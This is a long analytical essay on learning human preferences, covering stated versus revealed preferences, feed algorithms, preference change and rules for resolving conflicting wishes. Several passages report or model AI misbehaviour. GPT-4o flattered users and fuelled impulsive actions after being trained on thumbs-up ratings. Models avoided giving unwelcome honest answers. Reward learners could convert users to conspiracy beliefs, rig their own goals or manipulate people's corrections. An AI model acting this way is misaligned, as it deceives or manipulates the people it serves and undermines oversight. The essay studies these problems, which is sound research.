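Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with stated wishes on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm put at the top of each user's feed, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. A browser extension hid the feed while it gathered the tweets. The users then went through all the tweets in random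 order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, a very small difference. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter had found in randomised tests that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Compared with the recent tweets, the tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers with a lower opinion of that side.

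Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the user said they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. If what users say is the better guide to what they want, many of them want a calmer feed with very few tweets from their opponents.

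These results come from a single point in time, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The third feed was also chosen from a small pool of tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. With a larger pool, users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side.

A later study suggests that the conflict between words and actions depends on which actions a platform counts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values in the autumn of 2024. A language model then labelled the values expressed by posts in their feeds, such as tradition, caring or concern for nature. The researchers compared each user's ranking of values with the ranking in their feed using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are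 identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's selection from those posts went slightly against their values, with a correlation of −0.15. The correlation was much more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

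Users' reactions help explain this. The posts they liked or reposted tended to match their stated values (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41), but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Someone who cares about tolerance may reply to an intolerant post to object to it. X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so such an objection could count heavily toward showing that person more intolerant posts.

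Epstein and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that needs to be tested by experiment. They observed the feeds without changing them, and their data on personal reactions cover only 961 actions by 149 people, few of which were replies. Still, following someone, liking a post and arguing with a stranger are all behaviour, so a designer who trusts actions over words also has to choose which actions to trust.

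### How much social media use people would cut

Comparing feeds shows what people would rather see, but not whether they want to use the platform at all. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues tested this with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. What people do today therefore depends partly on what they did last month, and a system that observed these participants before the payments would infer a stronger liking for social media than one that observed them afterwards.

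To measure self-control, the researchers let some people set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day and were hard to override. The limits were optional, but 89% of these people used them, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. The fall in use is stronger evidence than this willingness to pay, since the gym experiments found that people often pay for commitments they don't need.

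Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, caused 31% of the participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This is about twice the reduction from the limits, which is plausible because a limit can prevent only the overuse that people foresee and decide to stop. The estimates varied widely between people, with self-control problems adding less than ten minutes a day for 22% of them and more than a hundred for 13%.

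The participants answered Facebook advertisements, and the researchers guided them through setting limits, so simply offering the feature would probably do less. Short video feeds have also spread widely since 2020. Treating the 31% as overuse assumes, as the long-run criterion does, that people's earlier wishes should take priority over their later ones.

Measures of well-being offer a check that depends less on that assumption, and they show modest gains. The people paid to cut back reported an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations in overall well-being, mostly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, depression or anxiety. The gain from the limits was 0.04 and could have been chance. Allcott and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which people stayed off Facebook or Instagram for five extra weeks and improved by about 0.05. Gains this small are compatible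 with a third of people's use being a mistake, because people can overuse something and still benefit from it. The researchers estimate that the overuse cost each person only about $4.62 over three weeks, while other estimates of a single platform's value to Americans range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

### The thumbs-up button

Chat assistants also learn from their users' reactions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and later said that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

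On 2 May 2025, OpenAI said that the update had added a new reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and it believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

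A few expert testers had told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company had no test specifically for flattery. Afterwards it said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

Neither a thumbs-up nor a rater's choice of the better of two answers shows whether the person would stand by that judgment later. Asking the same people a week later, for example, whether the advice had turned out well might have produced different data.

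### When "no preference" is an allowed answer

So far, the size of the gap between what people say and what they do has depended on which question researchers ask and which behaviour they count. It can also depend on whether people may decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this most clearly, in a study of 24 language models. Its results are not direct evidence about human preferences, but they show how much the method of measurement can matter.

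Each model ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in two ways. For the stated ranking, the researchers asked the model which value in every possible pair should take priority. For the "revealed" ranking, they gave the model 3,000 moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions that served different values, and counted which values its choices favored. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

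When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation varied widely and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose for most models, reaching about 0.7 for Llama. When they could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

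The explanation is that the researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. When a model has to choose between two values it treats as equal, its answer is arbitrary but still affects its ranking. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions removed these weak comparisons and kept the firm ones. But in the dilemmas, many models declined to choose so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. A researcher could therefore report that the same model mostly acts on its stated values or that it hardly does.

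Similar tests have another weakness. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then what a driverless car should do if saving five pedestrians meant hitting one person, or two. They found that small changes like this often altered the answer, and treated the answers about specific situations as revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that these situations are hypothetical too, so the test compares one kind of statement with another. The objection also applies to the dilemmas in *Mind the Gap*. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues instead had 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. The models tended to pick the shorter version of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome to the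 person asking.

Indifference also matters in research on people. When Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robot from human judgements, they let raters call two clips equally good or say they could not compare them. Milli and colleagues let Twitter users answer "indifferent". When they built the feed based on users' stated preferences, they chose at random between tweets with the same rating. When they used the same answers but broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed contained far less hostile content and no longer favoured the reader's own side more than Twitter's algorithm did.

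"No preference" can also mean two different things. Suppose Ruth says she can't choose between writing and watching videos. She may value them equally, or she may find them too different to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test that can sometimes distinguish these cases by adding a small bonus to one option. If Ruth is indifferent, offering her a dollar to write should make her choose writing. If she can't compare the two, she will probably still be undecided. A system that made her pick one would record a preference in both cases.

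## Preferences that change while they are being learned

Making Ruth pick can also change what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people who had just chosen between two things came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens most often when the original preference is weak or uncertain. So if Ruth is undecided between writing and videos, an assistant that asks her to choose may give her a preference she didn't have before. If it asks again a week later, her answer will seem to confirm the first one.

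### Questions that create their answers

A 1950 study described in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) shows how large such effects can be. It asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters come in and send home the news as they saw it, and whether a communist country such as Russia should let American reporters do the same. 36% of people would admit the communist reporters when that question came first, and 73% when it came second. Support for admitting the American reporters was 90% when that question came first and 66% when it came second, according to the blog post *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*.

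If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 37% of people would have given the opposite answer about communist reporters had the questions been asked in a different order.

Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, attributes this to a norm of fairness. People find it awkward to refuse Russian reporters just after demanding access for American ones, or to demand access for Americans just after refusing Russians. The effect was smaller but still clear in American surveys from the late 1970s. Smith's counts imply that about 57% would admit Russian reporters when asked about them first, and 76% when asked about them second. Nearly everyone who would admit the Russians also wanted access for Americans, whatever the order. Among those who would keep the Russians out, 40% wanted access for Americans when asked about Americans first, but only 22% did when asked about them second.

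*Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* argues that most of these people had no settled view. They had mild leanings towards both press freedom and nationalism, and the first question brought one of them to mind. On this view, neither order gives the truer answer, even though people who start with the American reporters have thought about fairness by the time they reach the communists, and people who start with the communists may have thought harder about national security. A better survey would have no hidden answer to find, and a system that chooses the order of its questions can choose the result.

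Answers to moral questions can be influenced in the same way. *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* reports that support for legal assisted dying in cases of chronic disease scored 29% higher when the question described a situation than when it used abstract concepts. People were also more favourable to the less controversial cases if they had considered the most controversial ones first.

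Some attitudes hold steady when the order of questions changes. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 Germans whether they supported government help for others in Germany and in the European Union, and the order made no significant difference. They suggest that people have firm views on this subject, but they didn't test that explanation, and 79% of their sample were highly educated. Smith also suspected that people with weak attitudes are the easiest to move. Questions about feeling powerless and left out lowered confidence in big companies by 23 percentage points among people in the middle of the alienation scale, compared with 6 among the most alienated. But Smith found little other evidence that the middle group had weak attitudes, and called the idea plausible but unproven.

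### Reversals and lasting changes

The effect of a survey question may wear off within the hour. Ruth's change of mind in the evening is also brief, since she wants to write again by breakfast. A month of records therefore contains both of her wishes many times, and an assistant can ask her about each while she holds the other.

The addict on Armstrong's list wants to stay addicted but would once have chosen never to start. This change is more lasting. His old preference doesn't return each morning, so a system that begins observing him now will detect no lapses to correct.

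The AI could study similar people who have never taken the drug, and find that they don't want to take it. This would show that people want different things before and after starting, but it wouldn't explain why. Perhaps the addict discovered that the drug was more pleasant than he had expected. In that case his tastes haven't changed and his present view is better informed. Or perhaps the drug changed what he cares about, so that neither view corrects the other.

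*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) holds that new beliefs and passing bodily states generally shouldn't count as changes of preference. Someone who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another still has the same tastes. But current reward-learning methods don't separate these causes, so a system may record a full stomach, a new belief and a change of values in the same way.

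People sometimes foresee a lasting change in their preferences and try to resist it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will inherit vast estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as dead and of the man asking as a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

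Parfit thought that a person's survival over time consists of connections such as memories, intentions and values, which can be stronger or weaker. If so, the wife could reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one cannot release her from it. But the older man is the one who will suffer from her refusal, and he may have changed his mind because he learned something about farming or revolutions. A rule that let a person's younger self bind his older self would also let a young bigot bind the more tolerant man he became.

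### A machine that can cause the change

An AI assistant could be in the wife's position, and it may also have caused the change. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which simple software agents encouraged cooperation between particular pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose overall. This shows that software can alter the behaviour from which a learner would infer people's values, though it doesn't show that anyone's values changed.

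Carroll and colleagues set out a formal model of the problem. The usual model of an AI's decisions contains a set of situations S, a set of actions A, a rule T for what happens next, and one reward function. Theirs adds a set Θ of the states of mind that the person could be in, each with its own reward function:

$$\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle,\qquad T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

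Here $R_\theta$ is how a person in state of mind θ rates what happens at each step, including steps when she is in a different state of mind. The rule T gives the probability of each new situation and state of mind, given the current ones and the AI's action. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

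In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. If it does, he becomes a believer, or remains one. If it does nothing, he is his ordinary self the next day. He rates each day as follows:

| The AI's action | Rating by ordinary Bob | Rating by Bob the believer |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts as his ordinary self and the AI plans for ten days. Judged by his initial preferences, doing nothing is worth 100 and showing him the theories every day is worth −1,000, so the AI leaves him alone. Judged by his preferences on each day, showing him the theories is worth −100 on the first day and 100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800. Doing nothing is still worth only 100, so the AI converts him, as it would over any period of three days or more. Judged by his final preferences, showing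 him the theories every day is worth 1,000, and the AI would convert him even if it planned for only one day.

The initial standard seems right for Bob only if he is not yet a believer when the AI arrives. If he already is, an AI following the standard would keep him one, and would convert him again if he ever recovered. A therapy chatbot that followed it would encourage a user's unhealthy thought patterns because he endorsed them at the start, even if he would later have questioned them.

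The initial standard doesn't even prevent the AI from changing people. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. The AI is judged by that ambition, so it should push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but the AI keeps him at it because his earlier self would have approved.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a fault in each:

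| Standard for judging the AI's actions | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | The AI gains by converting Bob |
| Her final preferences | The AI gains by converting Bob, even in a single day |
| Her initial preferences | The AI keeps a believer believing and pushes Derek into poetry |
| The preferences she would have had without the AI | It still pushes Derek into poetry, and cannot aim for better preferences than she would have reached alone |
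| Her preferences at each moment, with a ban on altering how they develop | Teaching or therapy that changes what she wants is forbidden |
| Her preferences at each moment, looking only one step ahead | The AI cannot plan, and may still offer clickbait |
| One state of mind that the designers pick | The designers have to know which one is right |
| All her possible preferences, none of which may rate the result worse than doing nothing | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

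The last of these is their own proposal. It allows an AI to change someone if every version of her would approve, and then requires the AI to choose a permitted course of action that no other permitted course improves on. In Bob's case, the only permitted course is to do nothing.

This result seems good for Bob but less clearly so for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energised she is glad of them and wants more. Carroll and colleagues give her exactly the same numbers as Bob, so a standard that uses only the numbers has to treat the two alike. Yet many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and would at least consider nudging Diana. The addict's case could also have the same numbers.

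Even if designers make the person's state of mind part of the situation and use a single reward function, they must still decide which state of mind judges each step. Shortening the period for which the AI plans helps in some cases. For example, converting Bob doesn't raise the total reward over two days if each day is judged by his preferences at the time. But clickbait gets attention at once and loses the user's trust later, so an AI that plans only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube tried longer planning periods partly for this reason. With a long enough period, however, an AI that serves people's preferences at each moment will change those preferences whenever doing so gives it a higher long-run average reward than it could otherwise earn.

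Carroll and colleagues match existing systems to these standards, with some simplification. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time come closest to judging by the preferences of the moment. Chat assistants trained on raters' comparisons come close to the final standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. A model can therefore score well by flattering its raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

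### Weighing one self against another

The model assumes that the system already knows how Bob would rate everything as a believer. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that people facing some of life's biggest choices cannot know how they would rate things afterwards. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what she could not have learned any other way and also changes what she cares about. Having a child is the standard example. A woman who has no children can list the drawbacks, but on Paul's view she cannot work out how much she would value being a parent, so an assistant that asked her for a number would get a guess. Paul suggests that she could decide instead by asking whether she wants to find out who she would become.

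An AI might predict the number better than she can. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system could learn how people rate things in a given state of mind by studying others who are already in it, in this case parents. But parenthood may have given those parents the preferences they judge by. If most of them say they are glad, that is some evidence that she would be too. It doesn't show that her present reluctance is a mistake, just as the contentment of many believers wouldn't show that Bob should join them.

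Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, proposed in 2019 that someone making such a choice should take a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. In a simple version for Bob, if the AI does nothing, he remains his ordinary self and all his selves rate the ten days at 100. If it converts him, the Bob of the first day rates the ten days at −1,000 and the later Bobs rate them at 1,000. If the first Bob has half the weight, conversion averages 0, less than the 100 for doing nothing, so the AI should leave him alone. If he has 40% of the weight, conversion averages 200, so the AI should convert him. If each day's Bob counts equally, the first has only a tenth of the weight, and conversion averages 800.

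The answer therefore depends on the weights, which Bob's ratings don't determine. Parfit's view of survival might justify giving less weight to selves who have little in common with the present one. That would favour the young nobleman while he is young and the older man later.

Averaging also assumes that a unit of value means the same to every self. Doubling all the believer's ratings would not change his choices. But with half the weight on the first Bob, it would raise the value of conversion from 0 to 500, and the AI should then convert Bob.

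Kanwal and Tran propose judging a change in preferences by how it comes about. They want AI systems to keep the development of people's preferences coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, and to ensure that people can endorse it on reflection. This could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories misinform him, while a nudge to exercise need not deceive her. It also allows for people who try to change their own preferences, such as someone who goes to the opera hoping to learn to love it. But the proposal is a theoretical framework, and someone still has to say what counts as manipulation. Endorsement is also a weak safeguard if the influence shapes the person who gives it, since Bob would endorse his conversion once he believed the theories.

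### Learners that gain nothing by steering

A more modest aim is to stop a system from gaining by steering what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. She will ask one parent and adopt whichever goal that parent names. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker's goal would give her a reward of 10 and the doctor's only 1. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she will ask her mother, and so choose her own goal without learning anything.

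Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner can push it in this way. It is unriggable if, at every stage, the goal that the learner can expect to end up with is the same on average whatever it does. Seen from the start, this means that

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi)\,\bar R(h)\quad\text{is the same for every policy }\pi$$

where h is a complete record of the learner's actions and observations, and $\bar R(h)$ is the average of the reward functions it considers possible after that record, weighted by their probabilities.

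If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child's process is unriggable, because she has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent she asks. But when her parents disagree, her choice of whom to ask still determines her career. This cannot happen if the process is uninfluenceable, a stronger condition under which the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner cannot change, so that asking only reveals them. The child's process meets this condition if she knows that her parents agree but doesn't know on what.

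The weaker condition still allows strange behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white with the goal that white wins, or plays black with the goal that black wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals without swapping the colours. Each goal still has an even chance, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because its goal will then be to lose the game, which is much easier than winning.

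Armstrong and colleagues also simulated a robot in the child's position on a small grid, with money to collect if it was to be a banker and a stethoscope if it was to be a doctor. When the robot knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking and went straight for the money. This was worth 4.9 by its own uncertain standard but −0.1 by the doctor's goal. When the parents' answers were independent, the robot asked the father because he was closer, although the researchers had defined the mother's answer as the correct one. It expected to earn 5.2 on average but actually earned 2.45. A robot that could count only the mother's answer earned 5.0.

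That second robot used a method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. If engineers tell a machine to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if they instead tell it to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope had they never switched it on.

The drawback of this protection is that an assistant following the rule would serve the wishes Ruth would have had without the assistant. If talking to it helped her see that the novel wasn't working, it would disregard her new wish to give up the book.

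Designers would also have to get the learning process right in advance, down to defining what "asking" and "parent" mean. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so if people can correct a badly designed learner, the learner can manipulate their corrections. They leave open whether a process could be almost unriggable and still easy to change.

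When people have no settled view, the designers' choices also determine the answer. To stop a system from reordering the questions about reporters, the designers could count only the answers people give when the question about communist reporters comes first. In the 1950 study, that rule would have fixed support at 36%, while counting only the answers given when it comes second would have fixed support at 73%.

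## Rules for deciding which of a person's preferences count

Some people in the survey about reporters may have had no settled view. Ruth has two conflicting views about her evenings, and an assistant that knows both needs a rule for turning them into a decision. Some of the rules that economists and AI researchers have proposed leave such conflicts open. Others treat one side as a mistake, weigh the sides against each other, or defer to what a wiser version of the person would want.

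### Never overruling a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose the most cautious rule. Option x is better for someone than option y only if she never chooses y when x is available. They describe each choice by a set of options X and a condition d. The condition is any feature of the situation that may change what she picks but that an adviser should ignore, such as a default setting, the wording of a menu or the time at which she decides. If C(X, d) contains everything she would be willing to choose in that situation, then

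$$x\,P^{*}\,y\quad\text{exactly when}\quad y\notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every }(X,d)\text{ that offers both }x\text{ and }y$$

Suppose someone chooses a over b, b over c and c over a when she sees two options at a time, and chooses a when she sees all three. Her choices between pairs form a circle. The rule avoids the circle by ranking a above b and b above c, and leaving a and c unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never produces a circle if the adviser knows what she would choose from every set. They also prove that any rule that ranks more options will sometimes overrule a choice.

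Ruth wrote on three evenings and watched videos on 27, so under the rule neither option is better. Even if she had watched videos on all 30, locking the video site for the evening on a single morning would leave the two unranked. But if she never does her tax paperwork when she could write or watch videos, the rule counts both as better than paperwork. An assistant that followed the rule would not push her towards her tax return, but it could not determine whether working on her novel is better than watching videos.

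Bernheim and Rangel discuss a person who chooses one thing the day before and another when the day comes. They argue that choices alone can't show which of the two is the better guide, so they count both and accept the ambiguity.

Someone also has to decide which features belong to the option and which belong to the condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if another person made the choice. A car stays red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. They also count hunger as part of what the person experiences, and inspiration might work the same way. Writing while inspired and writing while uninspired would then be different options, and Ruth's 3 evenings would no longer conflict with her 27.

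For a present-biased person who foresees her own behaviour, Bernheim and Rangel calculate exactly how much stays open. Let a plan give her u₁ units of value today, u₂ tomorrow and so on, and leave out ordinary discounting. There are two ways to add them up:

$$U=u_1+\beta u_2+\beta u_3+\dots\qquad W=u_1+\beta u_2+\beta^2u_3+\dots$$

U is the value she places on a plan today. Plan A is better than plan B only if W for A is greater than U for B. Suppose β is 0.5, A gives her 6 units on each of three days, and B gives her 9, 2 and 2. A provides 18 units in total and B provides 13. She would pick A today, since U is 12 for A and 11 for B. But W for A is 10.5, which is less than U for B, so the rule doesn't rank them. The rule has to hold however her decisions are arranged, and some sequence of daily temptations would lead her to B even though A was available.

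The powers of β shrink so quickly that, even at a mild β of 0.95 per day, a reward a year away counts under W for less than a hundred-millionth of its value. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

### Leaving out some of the choices

If the adviser ignores some choices, fewer conflicts remain and the rule can rank more options. Bernheim and Rangel would ignore a choice if the person misunderstood what she was choosing between, because she wasn't paying attention, forgot something or predicted the consequences wrongly. For example, Americans in Britain sometimes look left, see no traffic and step in front of a car coming from the right, but this doesn't mean they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if the person made it under such a misunderstanding and her other choices contradict it.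 They would use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to identify these cases.

This rule might remove a few of Ruth's evenings. If the next video starts automatically and she thinks it is nine o'clock when it is midnight, she has misunderstood her options. But when she picks up the tablet at eight, she knows she could write instead. To rank writing above videos, the adviser would have to discard all 27 evenings of videos, and most of them involve no misunderstanding.

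Bernheim and Rangel also consider ignoring decisions that people make in stages and counting only those that settle everything at once. The best plan for someone spreading her spending over time is then the one she prefers at the first moment. For Ruth, this rule favours writing every evening if the record begins at breakfast, but every evening except the first if the record begins at eight in the evening. Bernheim and Rangel hope to justify such exclusions by looking for coherent patterns of behaviour, but they admit that any behaviour looks coherent in a small enough sample.

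### Is there a rational person inside?

Many economists go further and treat inconsistent choices in general as mistakes. They try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly, and use that to measure her welfare. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Setting Ruth's β to 1 is one example. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes another, in which a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about medical risks. The doctor fits a model that includes her biases about probabilities and losses, replaces those biases with the values that are correct under standard theory, and chooses the treatment accordingly.

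Infante and colleagues accept that this can work when an outside standard exists. Households often fail to pick the cheapest tariff for the same electricity, and hardly anyone doubts that they would rather pay less. Usually no such standard exists. In one experiment, students who had just been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, but students who could choose either a mug or money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the first figure is too high or the second too low.

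Their main objection is that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who use the method assume that this inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, but they do not explain what reasoning would produce them. Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows what the cake would do to his arteries and how much he would enjoy it, but those facts may not determine which food is better for him, and he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. If he follows that feeling, he makes no error of reasoning. So even with all his errors removed, Joe's choices may still depend on how the food is arranged.

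If a rational person had to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. But an arbitrary ranking that an imaginary person would invent is hardly a preference Joe already has.

A perfected Ruth would know how good her novel could be and how much rest she needs, and she would have the self-control to do whatever she judged best. If she judged that the novel mattered more, purification would give the assistant a clear answer. But if a finished book and a year of restful evenings are too different for her to rank, her choice might still depend on what was at hand. She might write when her laptop was open on the desk and watch videos when her tablet was on the sofa.

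### Replies to the objection

Thoma (2020), discussing Sugden's later book, calls the objection powerful. Hausman defended a version of purification by arguing that if Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets eating sugar, then he truly prefers the fruit. Infante and colleagues answered that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. He thinks about his waistline in front of the mirror and about the cake at the counter, and anyone who says he truly prefers the fruit has to explain why his judgment at the mirror is better. In their reply to Hausman, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

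DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, offers a more detailed defence that does not assume a perfect inner reasoner. Some people have a value commitment, a lasting attachment to something such as health. They feel this attachment, act on it and believe they have good reason to keep it. DesRoches takes a person's true preferences to be the ones that fit a plan based on such a commitment. Joe can eat some cake without making a mistake, because a healthy diet leaves room for it. He can also abandon the commitment after reconsidering it.

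It can even be reasonable for Joe to break his plan when a temptation is strong enough. DesRoches borrows a test for this from the philosopher David Gauthier. Giving in is reasonable if, at the moment of choice, Joe would still do it even if it meant giving in to every temptation of the same strength.

Gauthier's test works well on Ruth's numbers. On an ordinary evening, she gains 1 unit by giving in, but would lose 20 by giving in on ten later evenings as well, so she should write. When she has a fever, she gains 15 units by skipping her writing that night and 5 on each later evening when she is equally ill, so she should go to bed. Under Ainslie's rigid rules, she had to write even with a fever, but under Gauthier's test, skipping one night risks more skipping only on evenings when she is just as ill.

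The account helps only if Ruth really is committed to her novel. DesRoches says it covers only people with such a commitment, which excludes the version of Ruth who merely likes to talk about being a novelist. DesRoches leaves it to economists to tell the two apart, and remarks that a preference can be real even if it is hard to detect.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to defend purification by changing what "rational" means. The objection concerns procedural rationality, which is about how someone reasons. The paper instead relies on structural rationality, which is about whether a person's attitudes fit together. An economist can ask what would make someone's attitudes consistent without supposing that a flawless reasoner lives inside her. That avoids the psychological difficulty, but there are often several ways to make attitudes consistent. Ruth would be consistent if she wrote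 every evening as planned, and equally consistent if she stopped planning to write.

Even successfully purifying Ruth's preferences might not show what is good for her. Fanciullo warns in *On Sense and Preference* that satisfying the preferences of someone's perfectly rational self might not appeal to her actual self, and might even upset her. Fanciullo also distinguishes two meanings of "preference". A woman who drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober prefers water in the sense that she chooses it, all things considered, but prefers wine in the sense that it attracts her more. If Ruth wrote every night only because she had promised a friend a manuscript, her choices would be perfectly consistent but would be little evidence of what she enjoys or finds appealing. An assistant would have to know whether its job was to help her do what she had decided or to make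 her life go better.

### Adding up every wish

Armstrong argued in 2018 that researchers were trying to resolve people's values too elegantly. He said simple theories ignored most of what people care about, while careful ones covered only tiny parts of it, such as when to divert a runaway trolley. He wanted a method that covered everything, even if it was only adequate.

His method starts with all the statements about values that a person might accept. Each statement gets a weight from 0 to 100 for how strongly she accepts it. Each statement also supports or opposes particular goals, or other statements, on a scale from 1 to −1. The AI multiplies the weights by the degrees of support and adds the results into a single reward function. Opposing a goal is different from wanting its reverse, since a man who wishes he didn't care about being thin does not wish to be fat. Opposition can therefore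 reduce a goal's weight to zero but not below it.

Suppose Ruth's wish to watch videos weighs 60 and her wish to write weighs 55. She also believes that short-term wants matter less. That belief weighs 20 and opposes the videos at full strength. The AI goes through the three statements in every possible order, and each statement affects only those that come after it:

$$W_\sigma(v)=\max\Big(0,\;W(v)+\sum_{u\ \text{before}\ v}\theta(u,v)\,W_\sigma(u)\Big)$$

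Here σ is the order, W(v) is the original weight of statement v, and θ(u, v) is how far statement u supports or opposes v. In three of the six orders, Ruth's belief about short-term wants comes before the videos and cuts their weight to 40. In the other three, it comes after them, and their weight stays at 60. Their average weight is 50, so writing wins by 55 to 50. If the AI subtracted the 20 in full, the videos would fall to 40 and writing would win by more.

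The choice of calculation can change which option wins. If Ruth's belief about short-term wants weighed only 8, averaging would reduce the videos to 56, still ahead of writing, while subtracting in full would reduce them to 52, behind it. Ruth's wishes don't determine which calculation is right.

Armstrong averaged over the possible orders of the statements because statements can oppose each other in a circle. Suppose Ruth believes both that plans matter more than moods and that moods matter more than plans. Each belief has a weight of 20 and fully opposes the other. Whichever comes first keeps its weight and cancels the other, so each averages 10. The calculation always ends, but it represents Ruth's contradiction as two weak opinions.

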